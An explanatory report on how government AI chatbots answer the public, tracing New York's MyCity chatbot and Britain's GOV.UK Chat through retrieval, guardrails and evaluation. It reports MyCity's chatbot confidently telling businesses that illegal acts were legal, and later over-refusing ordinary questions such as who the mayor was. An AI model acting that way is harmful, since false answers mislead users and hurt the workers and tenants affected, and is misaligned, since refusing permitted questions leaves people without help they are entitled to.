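# Bias and hallucination in government AI systems that answer the public, and what guardrails can do about them

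## How a government chatbot produces an answer, and the ways it can go wrong

A government chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, health or the law on behalf of a public body. Older ones matched each question to a reply that an official had written in advance. Newer ones use a large language model ("model" for short), which is a program trained on text. It writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what might come next. A model can take a question in the citizen's own words and write a new reply, but no official reads that reply before the citizen does.

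Such tools are now common on government websites. *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues, 2026), a study ordered by the European Commission, found that 23% of the public portals its testers visited across all 27 EU countries in November 2025 offered live support through an AI chatbot. The figure for 2024 was 26%, but the drop comes mainly from a change in how the testers classified services. The study does not separate chatbots that run on large language models from simpler ones. In Britain, no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use, according to *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Ian Murray (2026). But a single tool can reach many people. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the British government opened its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to users of an app with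 563,000 registered users.

### From question to answer

Suppose a country's law gives a heating grant each winter to any household with savings of £16,000 or less. A woman asks her government's chatbot, "I have £12,000 in savings. Can I get the heating grant?" The right answer is yes.

Before a user types a question, the operator has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and that the user normally cannot see. It might tell the model to answer only from official guidance, write plainly and keep out of party politics. These instructions are text like the rest of the model's input, and they make the wanted behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it.

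The chatbot then checks her question. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the British technology ministry's (DSIT's) public record of its system, a filter rejects any question that contains details such as an email address or a card number, and the model sorts the rest by type to decide how to respond.

Next the system looks for official pages that bear on the question. This is the first half of retrieval-augmented generation, a design in which the system finds relevant documents and then has the model answer from them. The British government's guide *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, sets out the procedure. Software cuts the official pages into chunks ahead of time and turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns that into an embedding too and ranks the chunks by how close they lie to it. A common measure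 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For a question q and a chunk d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The system passes on the highest-ranking chunks, often after ranking them a second time. The value reflects how similar the texts are in subject, not whether they are true. A page with last year's savings limit scores about as high against the woman's question as a page with this year's, so the operator needs another way to keep old pages out or rank them lower.

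The software then combines the system prompt, the question and the retrieved chunks into one input, and the model writes a reply. No mechanism restricts the reply to those chunks, and the model's training still affects which words it is likely to produce. GOV.UK Chat's designers instruct the model to ignore its training data, but they cannot enforce this. *AI Insights* warns that when the retrieved sources are incomplete or contradict one another, the model may still make up details to produce a coherent answer.

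The draft may then go through another check, in which a second model looks for problems with tone or content and can block the draft. If it passes, the woman sees the answer, usually with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

### Why the answer can change from day to day

If she asks again on Thursday, she may get a different reply, partly by chance. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 as its opening word and "No" a probability of 0.1. About one reply in ten will open with "No", and the rest of that reply will tend to fit the opening. An operator can remove most of the variation by setting the model always to choose the most likely piece of text, but that piece may still be wrong.

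The material behind the answer also changes. GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 100,000 pages, and DSIT notes that the number changes daily. "Heating grant" and "help with my gas bill" may bring back different pages. The user's earlier questions may also affect the results, since some systems rewrite each new question in light of the conversation so far.

Operators and their suppliers also change the system itself, by swapping in a new model or editing the system prompt. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a change from random variation in the replies. America.gov, the US federal chatbot, contradicted President Trump about the 2020 election when it opened on 29 September 2026, but about two days later it had stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Testers therefore can't reliably judge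 how a system answers a question from a single reply.

### Five faults, and refusal

Suppose first that the official page is up to date and the chatbot replies, "No, the savings limit is £6,000." The reply is false and contradicts the page the model was given. This is a hallucination, the usual name for a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service reported a few cases from an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

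A subtler reply would be, "Yes, and the money will reach you within four weeks." The page doesn't mention payment times, so it doesn't support this answer, though four weeks may be right if the model learned the figure in training. Evaluators therefore measure groundedness and factual accuracy separately. Groundedness is the degree to which an answer follows from the documents retrieved for it, whether or not those documents are true. Factual accuracy is how well the answer agrees with the facts, including current law. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists them as separate criteria, but the team checks accuracy against GOV.UK's own pages, so an answer that repeats an error on a page could pass both tests.

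Such errors do occur on official pages. If parliament raised the savings limit from £10,000 to £16,000 in April and nobody updated the guidance, the chatbot would reply, "No, the limit is £10,000." That answer would be fully grounded in the guidance but wrong. Human officials made the same mistake long before chatbots, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. A specialist told him a rule that Congress had repealed in 1982 and gave him an official form stating the same rule, which had been correct when the pensions agency wrote the form in 1981. Richmond worked overtime, exceeded the current limit, and lost six months of payments, $3,993 in all.

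Unequal treatment is harder to spot. Suppose two people with £12,000 in savings ask a chatbot the same question about eligibility, one in English and one in Polish. The chatbot gives the English speaker a yes, the deadline and a link to the form, but tells the Polish speaker only "Yes, you may be eligible". Both replies are accurate, so a checker who reads one answer at a time cannot see the problem. This is a form of bias in which the content or quality of answers varies with the user's sex, language, ethnicity or another such trait.

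Now suppose the chatbot replies, "Yes. You qualify because this government ended years of neglect by the last one." The woman gets the right answer about her grant, but it includes campaigning. Political slant is bias in which answers favour one side of a political dispute. It can enter through the model's training, the system prompt or the sources. *AI Insights* cautions that a search which favours pages with one perspective will carry that perspective into the answers. A government chatbot has a risk here that a commercial one does not, because ministers' own departments publish the pages it uses as sources.

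Finally, the chatbot may decline to answer, saying "I can't help with questions about savings." If no official page gives the limit, declining is correct, and referring the woman to the benefits office would make the reply useful. If a page states the limit plainly, declining is over-refusal, and she may never claim money she is legally entitled to. The Government Digital Service holds that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (UNC School of Law, 2025) summarises about a decade of research on automated guidance at US agencies by the law professors Leigh Osofsky and Joshua Blank. They found that agencies mostly judged their tools by user satisfaction and by how often the tools replied "I don't know", which gave developers a reason to prefer definite answers to nuanced ones.

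### Guardrails

A guardrail is a rule, filter or second model that checks a question before the system answers it, or an answer before the user sees it, and can block or change either. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses the word for components separate from the model. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. More capable ones are trained models that give each text a score, and the operator decides what happens at each level. In GovTech's example, the system logs a text that scores up to 0.33, warns the user if the score is above that but no higher than 0.66, and blocks anything higher.

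At any threshold, the guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false positive blocks an acceptable answer, such as a correct "yes" to the woman with £12,000, and a false negative lets an unacceptable answer through. A stricter threshold generally produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Other people use "guardrail" more loosely. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, counts laws, ethical principles and audits as guardrails in its survey *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Of the six kinds of safeguard that operators rely on within a chatbot, only the question filter and the answer check are guardrails in the strict sense.

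| Safeguard | How it works | What can slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Staff decide which pages the system may search | A page on the approved list that is out of date |
| Instructions | The system prompt tells the model how to answer | A reply in which the model departs from them |
| Question filter | Software blocks or redirects unsuitable questions | A bad answer to an innocent question |
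| Answer check | A rule or second model reads the draft and can stop it | Unequal treatment, which shows only when someone compares answers |
| Human review | Staff read past conversations or take over a live one | Most answers, which nobody reads in time |
| Warning | A notice tells users to check the answer against the linked pages | Any error, if the user does not check |

Van der Linden and colleagues found that only 17.3% of the chatbots on European portals could hand a conversation to a person. Warnings are common and easy to add. For example, the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes a notice headed "Check this answer". The notice leaves users to catch errors, even though they asked because they didn't know the answer.

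A guardrail also needs a standard to enforce. Public values are the standards a public body's answers should meet: the law, published policy, duties of office such as impartiality, and what the public considers important. They differ from the official position, which is what the government of the day says on a matter. That position may depart from the law, the evidence or earlier official records.

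### When the error carries a government's name

A general chatbot can get the heating grant wrong too, but the woman is more likely to believe the official one. In the first GOV.UK Chat trial, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error, which the Government Digital Service attributed to the GOV.UK brand's credibility. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a recommendation from the body that advises US agencies on procedure, adds that people may rely too heavily on guidance that seems personal. Someone who distrusts one company's chatbot can try another company, but only one authority pays the grant, and its rules bind the woman whether or not anyone explained them correctly.

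The government may not be bound by its own explanation. Richmond sued for his lost pension, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice from an official cannot entitle anyone to public money that a statute does not authorise. The court also worried that if errors created debts, agencies might cut back the free information they give. Osofsky and Blank report that people who use automated tools similarly cannot rely on the answers to escape a penalty. They proposed that agencies at least waive penalties for people who had reasonably relied on a wrong answer, but ACUS did not adopt the idea. People who cannot afford a lawyer or a tax adviser are harmed most, and they are also the most likely to use the tools.

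The US tax agency alone runs more than ten automated systems that together answer tens of millions of inquiries a year, so an error rate of 10% would mean millions of wrong answers, many of which would go unnoticed. An official who turns the woman down after the chatbot wrongly told her she qualified can see that something misled her. But if the chatbot wrongly tells her no, she never applies, and no official learns that she was entitled to the grant.

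## New York's MyCity chatbot: official advice to break the law

On 16 October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for people who run a business or want to start one. It was part of MyCity, a project to gather the city's services on one website. The New York City Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. According to the office's *Transcript* (2023), Mayor Eric Adams said at the launch that the city had confined the chatbot to information it knew to be accurate, so misinformation from the wider internet could not get in. But a model can still write things that are not in the sources it searches.

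The Markup, a nonprofit news site that investigates technology, tested the chatbot five months later. It published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, on 29 March 2024.

### Wrong answers, and the actual rules

The reporters asked ordinary questions that a landlord or a restaurant owner might ask, and the chatbot repeatedly told them that illegal conduct was legal. Rosalind Black, who directs housing work at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, later tried the chatbot and found further errors about tenants. Reuters, in a story that ThePrint carried, reported that the chatbot gave the wrong minimum wage, and the magazine Entrepreneur found a mistake in its answer about card surcharges.

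| Question | The chatbot's answer | The rule in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government help with rent? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
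| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, because no regulation forbids it | No, under a law the city council passed in 2020 |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |
| May a landlord lock a tenant out? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Must a shop post the full price, card surcharge included, before checkout? | No | Yes, under legislation in force since February 2024 |

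The ban on turning away tenants because of how they pay dated from 2008, and Quartz pointed out that the city's own website explained it.

The chatbot made the voucher error often. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, and Quartz got a correct answer to a similar question. But when ten Markup staff members each asked the voucher question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right a quarter of the time, and each reply had been independent of the others, the probability of ten wrong answers would have been 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

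Most of the errors told business owners that no rule prohibited what they asked about. *New York City's AI chatbot*, an Associated Press story from 3 April (Offenhartz, 2024), reported more such errors. When tested, the chatbot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten as long as it informed the customers. An owner has little reason to question a convenient answer, and the person it harms is usually a worker, a tenant or a customer who never saw the conversation.

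### What may have caused the errors

The city published very little about how the system worked. At the launch, its chief technology officer, Matt Fraser, said an internal team had led the work with outside partners and that the interface came from Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall told Reuters what was causing the errors. Any diagnosis therefore has to rely on the chatbot's answers and on information that came out later.

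The simplest explanation for the housing errors is that the chatbot's source material had no page on the relevant rules. In December 2025 the city's Office of Technology and Innovation described the original source material in a reply published with an audit of MyCity by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's elected auditor. The material came from the MyCity Business website and covered opening and running a small business, local taxes, registration, licences and training. The description does not mention tenants' rights. If those rules were missing, a question about locking out a tenant would have retrieved pages on another subject, or none.

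In other cases the search may have missed a page that existed. The best evidence comes from 2025, after the city had changed the system. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a test in which auditors asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful reply. When they changed the ending to "for 5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. Even "NYC" and "nyc" produced different results. The information was evidently available, so the fault probably lay in the search or in a filter that misjudged the question.

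A missing page explains why the chatbot lacked the right answer, but not why it gave a wrong one so firmly. It told The Markup that no regulations required businesses to accept cash, when it could have replied that it had no answer. This suggests that the model made up a plausible answer. The minimum wage error is harder to explain, because the outdated figure of $15 could have come from an old official page or from the model's training data.

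The error about tips seems to have had another cause. Wilkins, writing for the news site Futurism, described a reply that cited relevant information about tips but concluded from it that an employer could take a portion of them. If the citation was genuine, the search worked and the model misread the result, so better retrieval would not have prevented the error. A second model that compared the draft with the source might have caught it. The city did not describe any check of this kind, and the wrong answers that reached users suggest that any check it had was weak.

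Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a similar chatbot for a video lesson, loaded it with documents and asked it some of The Markup's questions. It answered the ones about landlords correctly. In an interview that Nieman Lab republished, he said the city's chatbot got so many basic questions wrong that he could not imagine the documents had been loaded at all. His demonstration shows that the technology could answer the landlord questions in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the city's system, because he had not seen that system from the inside and searching documents he had picked himself is easier than searching 2,000 pages.

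### Warnings, repairs and closure

From the start, a small note on the chatbot's page warned that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The same page said the chatbot was trained to provide official business information. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the technology office, told The Markup that the city had been clear that the tool was a pilot, and that it had already given thousands of people accurate answers.

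After the investigation, the city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning on its page. According to The Markup's early April 2024 follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the city now called the chatbot a beta product, told users to check every answer against the links, and advised them not to treat replies as legal or professional advice. The warning had no evident effect on the chatbot's replies. When a reporter then asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied that it was. Users could not always check the links, because the chatbot often gave none.

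The chatbot was still wrong about cash and the minimum wage in early April, according to the Reuters story in ThePrint. Over the following months, The Markup noticed that it had improved in some areas and seemed to accept fewer kinds of questions. The city nevertheless expanded it in March 2025 to cover general city services, adding articles from 311, the city's information line.

By the summer of 2025, over-refusal had become a large part of the problem. In a weekly report that the auditors examined, the technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked how close to the property line a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. It answered in detail when they asked again.

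The technology office rejected the criticism and said the chatbot was at least 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The New York City Comptroller disputed the calculation because the office had divided the number of accurate answers by only the questions it recorded. Dividing by all the questions users asked lowered the August 2025 figures to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office did not explain in its reply how its reviewers judged accuracy, so even the lower figures may be too high.

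The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the office said that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses (roughly 50 out of 2,200). Neither figure measures errors, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and a business owner who believes the chatbot's false answer that he may refuse cash has no reason to complain.

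The chatbot's end came through the city budget. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, he put its cost at around half a million dollars and admitted that saving this amount would not close the gap. Building the foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but nobody has published the running costs, so the full cost remains unclear. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, told the city council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record.

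The chatbot was still running when The Markup reported the mayor's decision. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

New York still uses chatbots. City & State New York (2026) lists one at the city's youth department that has used preset answers since 2020 and handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, about as many as the MyCity chatbot received in two months. Because its answers are preset, the software cannot make up a rule, though the answers can go out of date.

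### Did the city need the public to find the errors?

Adams defended the decision to leave the chatbot running, saying in April 2024 that people who know technology let users find the problems. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that was unreliable at first and got better. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told the Associated Press that the approach was "reckless and irresponsible".

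The mayor's argument has some merit. The public words questions in ways that designers don't foresee, and fluent civil servants testing the chatbot in an office might never have produced a failure like the summer camp example. The technology office found language problems and inconsistent answers in its weekly reviews of real conversations.

But the argument doesn't apply to the errors that made the news. City lawyers could have written fifty common questions about wages, tips, rent and payment, along with the correct answers, and tested the chatbot on them before launch. The office says it tested the chatbot in 2023, but it gave the auditors only a one-page summary, which they found was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate answers. The city could also have started with a small group of users who knew they were testing the chatbot, as the British government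 did with GOV.UK Chat.

Learning from use also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. Journalists exposed the chatbot's mistakes five months after launch, and the false answer about cash was still appearing nearly a week after The Markup reported it. Two years after launch, auditors were still getting contradictory replies, and officials told them they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. Apart from the warning it displays, a pilot with no end date and no standard to meet is hard to distinguish from an ordinary public service.

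MapQuest is also a poor comparison because a driver given wrong directions usually finds out within minutes. A landlord who turns away a voucher holder on the chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and the tenant is the one harmed.

### Who bears the loss

At a panel in March 2024, before the scandal broke, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, brought up an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup. Kim meant that a city cannot risk losing people's trust. Less reassuringly, American law makes it unlikely that a government would be held liable as the airline was.

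Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it replied that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, as a page linked in the reply explained. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

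Charles Richmond, the former Navy welder, received no payment even though he had acted in good faith on outdated official advice. The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court reasoned that if an employee's mistaken advice could create a right to payment, the employee could in effect spend money Congress had never authorised.

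That ruling covers claims for federal money, but most of the MyCity errors concerned permission to act. A restaurant fined for refusing cash would have to ask a New York court to stop the city from enforcing its own law, which the state's courts rarely do. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit that its staff had granted by mistake, even though the developer had already built above the legal height. A restaurant owner with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer would probably fare no better, though an official might choose to be lenient. This is a prediction, since The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

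A disclaimer matters more to a company than to a city. In a claim like Moffatt's, the customer must show that they reasonably relied on the answer. A prominent warning makes that harder to prove, so it can shift the loss from the company to the customer. In New York, the user would mostly have borne the loss anyway. The stronger warning could still persuade some owners to check the chatbot's answers. But China Daily (2024) quoted Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of the city's restaurants and bars, as saying that if he had to go back to his lawyers to find out whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose".

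A warning on the chatbot's page does not change what a business owner owes to other people. A waiter whose employer took his tips on the chatbot's advice still has a legal claim to them, and the employer would have to repay the money and could not recover it from the city. The voucher holder whom a landlord turned away never saw the warning. The penalty waiver that Osofsky and Blank proposed would spare the restaurant its fine but would not help the waiter or the voucher holder.

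In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose when they use automated customer service, let customers speak to a person, and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Judging by the auditors' tests, the city's own chatbot would have had difficulty meeting the last requirement.

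## GOV.UK Chat: how one government built its guardrails, layer by layer

New York City published little about how its chatbot worked. The Government Digital Service, the part of DSIT that runs the GOV.UK website, has released most of GOV.UK Chat's code, along with design decisions, notes for developers and trial results. An outsider can therefore follow a question almost all the way through the system, though some of the exact rules are in private files.

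The Government Digital Service (2025) chose "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?" as one of its examples because a good answer has to combine what the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department each offer.

### Choosing and splitting the pages

Most of the preparation happens before the parent asks anything. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. By DSIT's estimate, the chatbot could search about 100,000 of them in October 2025. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (May 2026), put the figure at 80,000. The software leaves out whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data. According to *Message Queue consumption*, a Government Digital Service note for developers, it also leaves out withdrawn pages and pages that are not in English, so the chatbot cannot search GOV.UK's Welsh pages.

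When a department publishes or edits a page, the chatbot's index updates almost at once. According to the Government Digital Service's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), the team chose this arrangement because the alternative data source could be several days old. If a department withdraws a page, the software deletes it from the index. This prevents some outdated answers, but a page that everyone has forgotten stays in the index and looks as official as the rest.

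In the 2023 trial the prototype worked with whole pages, and some were too long for the model to handle. The software now splits each page at its headings and keeps those headings attached to each chunk. The model can't use a chunk such as "You must claim within six months" unless a heading shows which benefit it concerns. In October 2025 the index held roughly 700,000 chunks, or about seven per page.

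The team could have used the Google product behind GOV.UK's ordinary search for this work. It decided against this in the Government Digital Service's *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), mainly because Google's automatic splitting let the team control only the size of the chunks. Splitting at headings lets the chatbot link to the exact part of a page it used, so a user has less to read when checking an answer. In return, the team accepted that its own approach would cost substantially more when usage was low.

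### Finding the right passages

The software uses an Amazon embedding model to find chunks close in meaning to the parent's question. Similarity alone doesn't account for whether a page is current or old, so the team added a second ranking. Staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight, so that current and relevant material would rank higher.

Suppose, for example, that an old consultation on childcare scores 0.82 for similarity and the current guide scores 0.78. If consultations have a weight of 0.5 and guides a weight of 1, and the software multiplies similarity by weight, the guide ranks higher, with 0.78 to the consultation's 0.41. The real formula may differ, but any such weighting requires someone to make an editorial judgement about which kinds of page deserve priority.

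The Government Digital Service reports that this search handles different wordings well, although some edge cases remain. New York's auditors found a similar problem when moving one word in a question about summer camps changed the result.

### Before the model writes anything

The parent's question first goes through the filter for personal data, which looks for simple patterns. It treats text with an @ sign in the middle and no spaces as an email address, and an unbroken run of 16 digits as a bank card number. If it finds even one match, the software rejects the question and tells the user. The filter takes little computing power and gives the same result every time, but it catches only data with a recognisable pattern, so the baby's name would pass. DSIT accepts that some personal data will get through and expects the check after generation to keep it out of the answer.

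The next safeguard uses a language model to check whether the question is an attempt to make the chatbot misbehave, and returns a pass or a fail.

A question router then decides what kind of reply to give. The model picks the response that fits the user's intent from a fixed list, with options such as returning a greeting, explaining that the chatbot can't give advice, or searching for an answer. "What help can I get?" should lead to a search. "Should I go back to work in the spring?" would probably count as a request for advice, which the chatbot declines while trying to offer another way forward. Because the model has to interpret the question, it can misclassify an ordinary one and refuse someone it should have helped.

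A related problem in the website pilot was that some people phrased questions too loosely for the system to answer with confidence, so they got no answer. The team responded by letting the chatbot ask what the user meant, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). By March 2026, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

### Writing the answer

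The software passes the chosen chunks to one of Anthropic's Claude models in JSON, a text format that labels every item. Each chunk comes with a description of its page and the headings above it. The model must reply in a fixed format and identify the pages it used. The system prompt tells it to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and to work through the problem in steps.

The Government Digital Service says this approach makes answers more accurate and complete and prevents made-up links. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the model answers only that part. The parent might get a list of national benefits and a note that GOV.UK has nothing on a particular local scheme.

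### The check after generation

In 2024, testers provoked bad answers that the team did not think better instructions could prevent, so it decided to check each draft answer before the user saw it. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) considers three ways to do this.

| Option | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Staff can see how each rule works and choose a different model for each | Slower and more expensive, and more likely to hit the supplier's usage limits |
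| One model call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Harder to see why a draft failed, and a long, complex prompt may not work |
| A model trained specially for the task | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs many examples, retraining and extra money to run |

The team chose one call, which at the time went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, because its tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost and with less delay, and a deadline for the pilot was close. It dropped the specially trained model after some preliminary work, and acknowledged that this would leave it without evidence for a proper comparison.

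The chatbot has since moved to Anthropic's models, but the April 2026 version of the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* still describes a checker that applies numbered rules to each draft. The checker returns "False" if the draft is acceptable. Otherwise, it returns "True" and the numbers of the rules the draft broke, such as "3, 4". The software then translates these numbers into names for staff.

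The developers give three example categories: personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. DSIT adds advice in general, and language, tone or quality outside the team's limits. The full list and its wording are private. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the prompts would help people misuse the system, and that they contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write.

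Those are good reasons, but secrecy matters more for political rhetoric than for card numbers, because people disagree about what counts as political rhetoric. A department's page might call its childcare offer the most generous ever. If the chatbot repeats the phrase, some people might see guidance and others campaigning, and a citizen can't look up how the government has set its checker to classify it.

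When a draft answer fails a guardrail check, the user doesn't see it. Under the 2024 design, the user saw a general message saying that the answer had triggered a guardrail. The team had considered naming the rule but chose a single message for the first version, and admitted that these messages would fall short of its usual design standards. If a guardrail wrongly blocked the answer to a harmless question, the user would have had no clue how to rephrase it.

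The team worried about such false positives because they would make the chatbot less useful, but it was willing to accept false negatives in a closed pilot. Accepting them is harder to defend in a service open to the public. The team's report on its pilots gives neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate.

The named categories also don't cover a polite, neutral sentence that gives the wrong income limit for childcare, because it contains no personal data, crime or politics. Unless the private rules on quality catch the error, the user depends on good pages, good retrieval and the instructions to the model. Live monitoring helps somewhat, since software flags possible problems for staff to review and the system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, but the parent has already read the answer by the time staff review it.

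### Speed against checking

Each layer of checking takes time. In the pilots, the average answer took 10.7 seconds. The Government Digital Service says this is largely because it favoured accuracy, and the newest models were more powerful but slower than older ones. When it asked 144 people to compare answers at four speeds, they were more satisfied with the faster ones.

Commercial chatbots make the wait feel shorter by streaming, or showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but it conflicts with the check after generation, because the parent may have read the bad sentence before the checker reaches it. Checking one paragraph at a time would reduce the delay, but it could miss problems that span paragraphs, such as a second paragraph that contradicts the first. The team expects that streaming would require a substantial redesign of some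 guardrails.

The same pressure influenced the choice to use one checking call instead of several. More checking makes people wait longer for each answer, and those who give up may turn to a commercial chatbot that never searches the official guidance.

### Six ways to judge an answer

The team measures every change to the system against six criteria. The examples of failure in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

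| Criterion | What the team looks for | How an answer to the parent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved | It adds a payment date that the content doesn't mention |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains how to register the birth |
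| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives last year's rate of benefit |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details | It leaves out an income limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It mentions a grant on Monday but not on Tuesday |
| Reputational safety | The answer contains nothing inappropriate that would damage trust | It praises the government's record on families |

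The evaluator checks an answer's groundedness against the passages the search retrieved, and its factual accuracy against GOV.UK as a whole. Suppose a grant has different rules in Scotland and the search misses the page that explains them. An answer based on the general page would be fully grounded but wrong for an applicant in Scotland. Neither comparison would reveal a mistake on GOV.UK itself.

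To test the system automatically, staff write questions with ideal answers, and a model compares the chatbot's replies with them. DSIT lists factual precision and factual recall among the measures. In their usual form, these are

precision = correct facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

recall = correct facts in the answer / all facts in the ideal answer

If the ideal answer names five kinds of help, and the chatbot names three of them plus one that doesn't exist, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. An answer that named only Child Benefit would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/5, so a team that measured only precision would reward very short answers.

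The automated score for groundedness is more lenient than the criterion it serves. A developer on the project, chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, set out how the newer code calculates it. One of OpenAI's open models extracts the facts from the sources and the claims from the answer, then marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" ("I don't know"). Only a "no", meaning that the sources contradict the claim, lowers the score:

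score = 1 − (contradicted claims / all claims)

If the sources support six of an answer's ten claims, contradict one and don't mention the other three, the answer scores 0.9, although only 60% of its claims have support. A made-up payment date would not lower the score if the sources didn't mention payment dates. The method comes from DeepEval, a widely used testing toolkit. A colleague soon noticed that the same leniency gave an answer a perfect 1.0 when a fault in one test command had left out the sources altogether. The code dates from after the pilots, so it does not undermine their results, but it shows how much a percentage can depend on how the evaluator treats unsupported claims.

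### What the pilots found

The team has run three trials with the public, each on a different version of the system.

| | 2023 trial | Website pilot, from 2024 | App pilot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | – | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | A sample | 1,084, scored by hand | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | – | 73% |
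| Satisfied | Just under 65% | – | 64% |

The 2023 prototype ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and its answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. For the website pilot, the team gave 99 people five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week, and traced 4,764 journeys through the service. The app pilot lasted four weeks and focused on what had changed.

During this work, the Government Digital Service reports, accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools together judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK. The remaining 10% is not a hallucination rate, because many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question.

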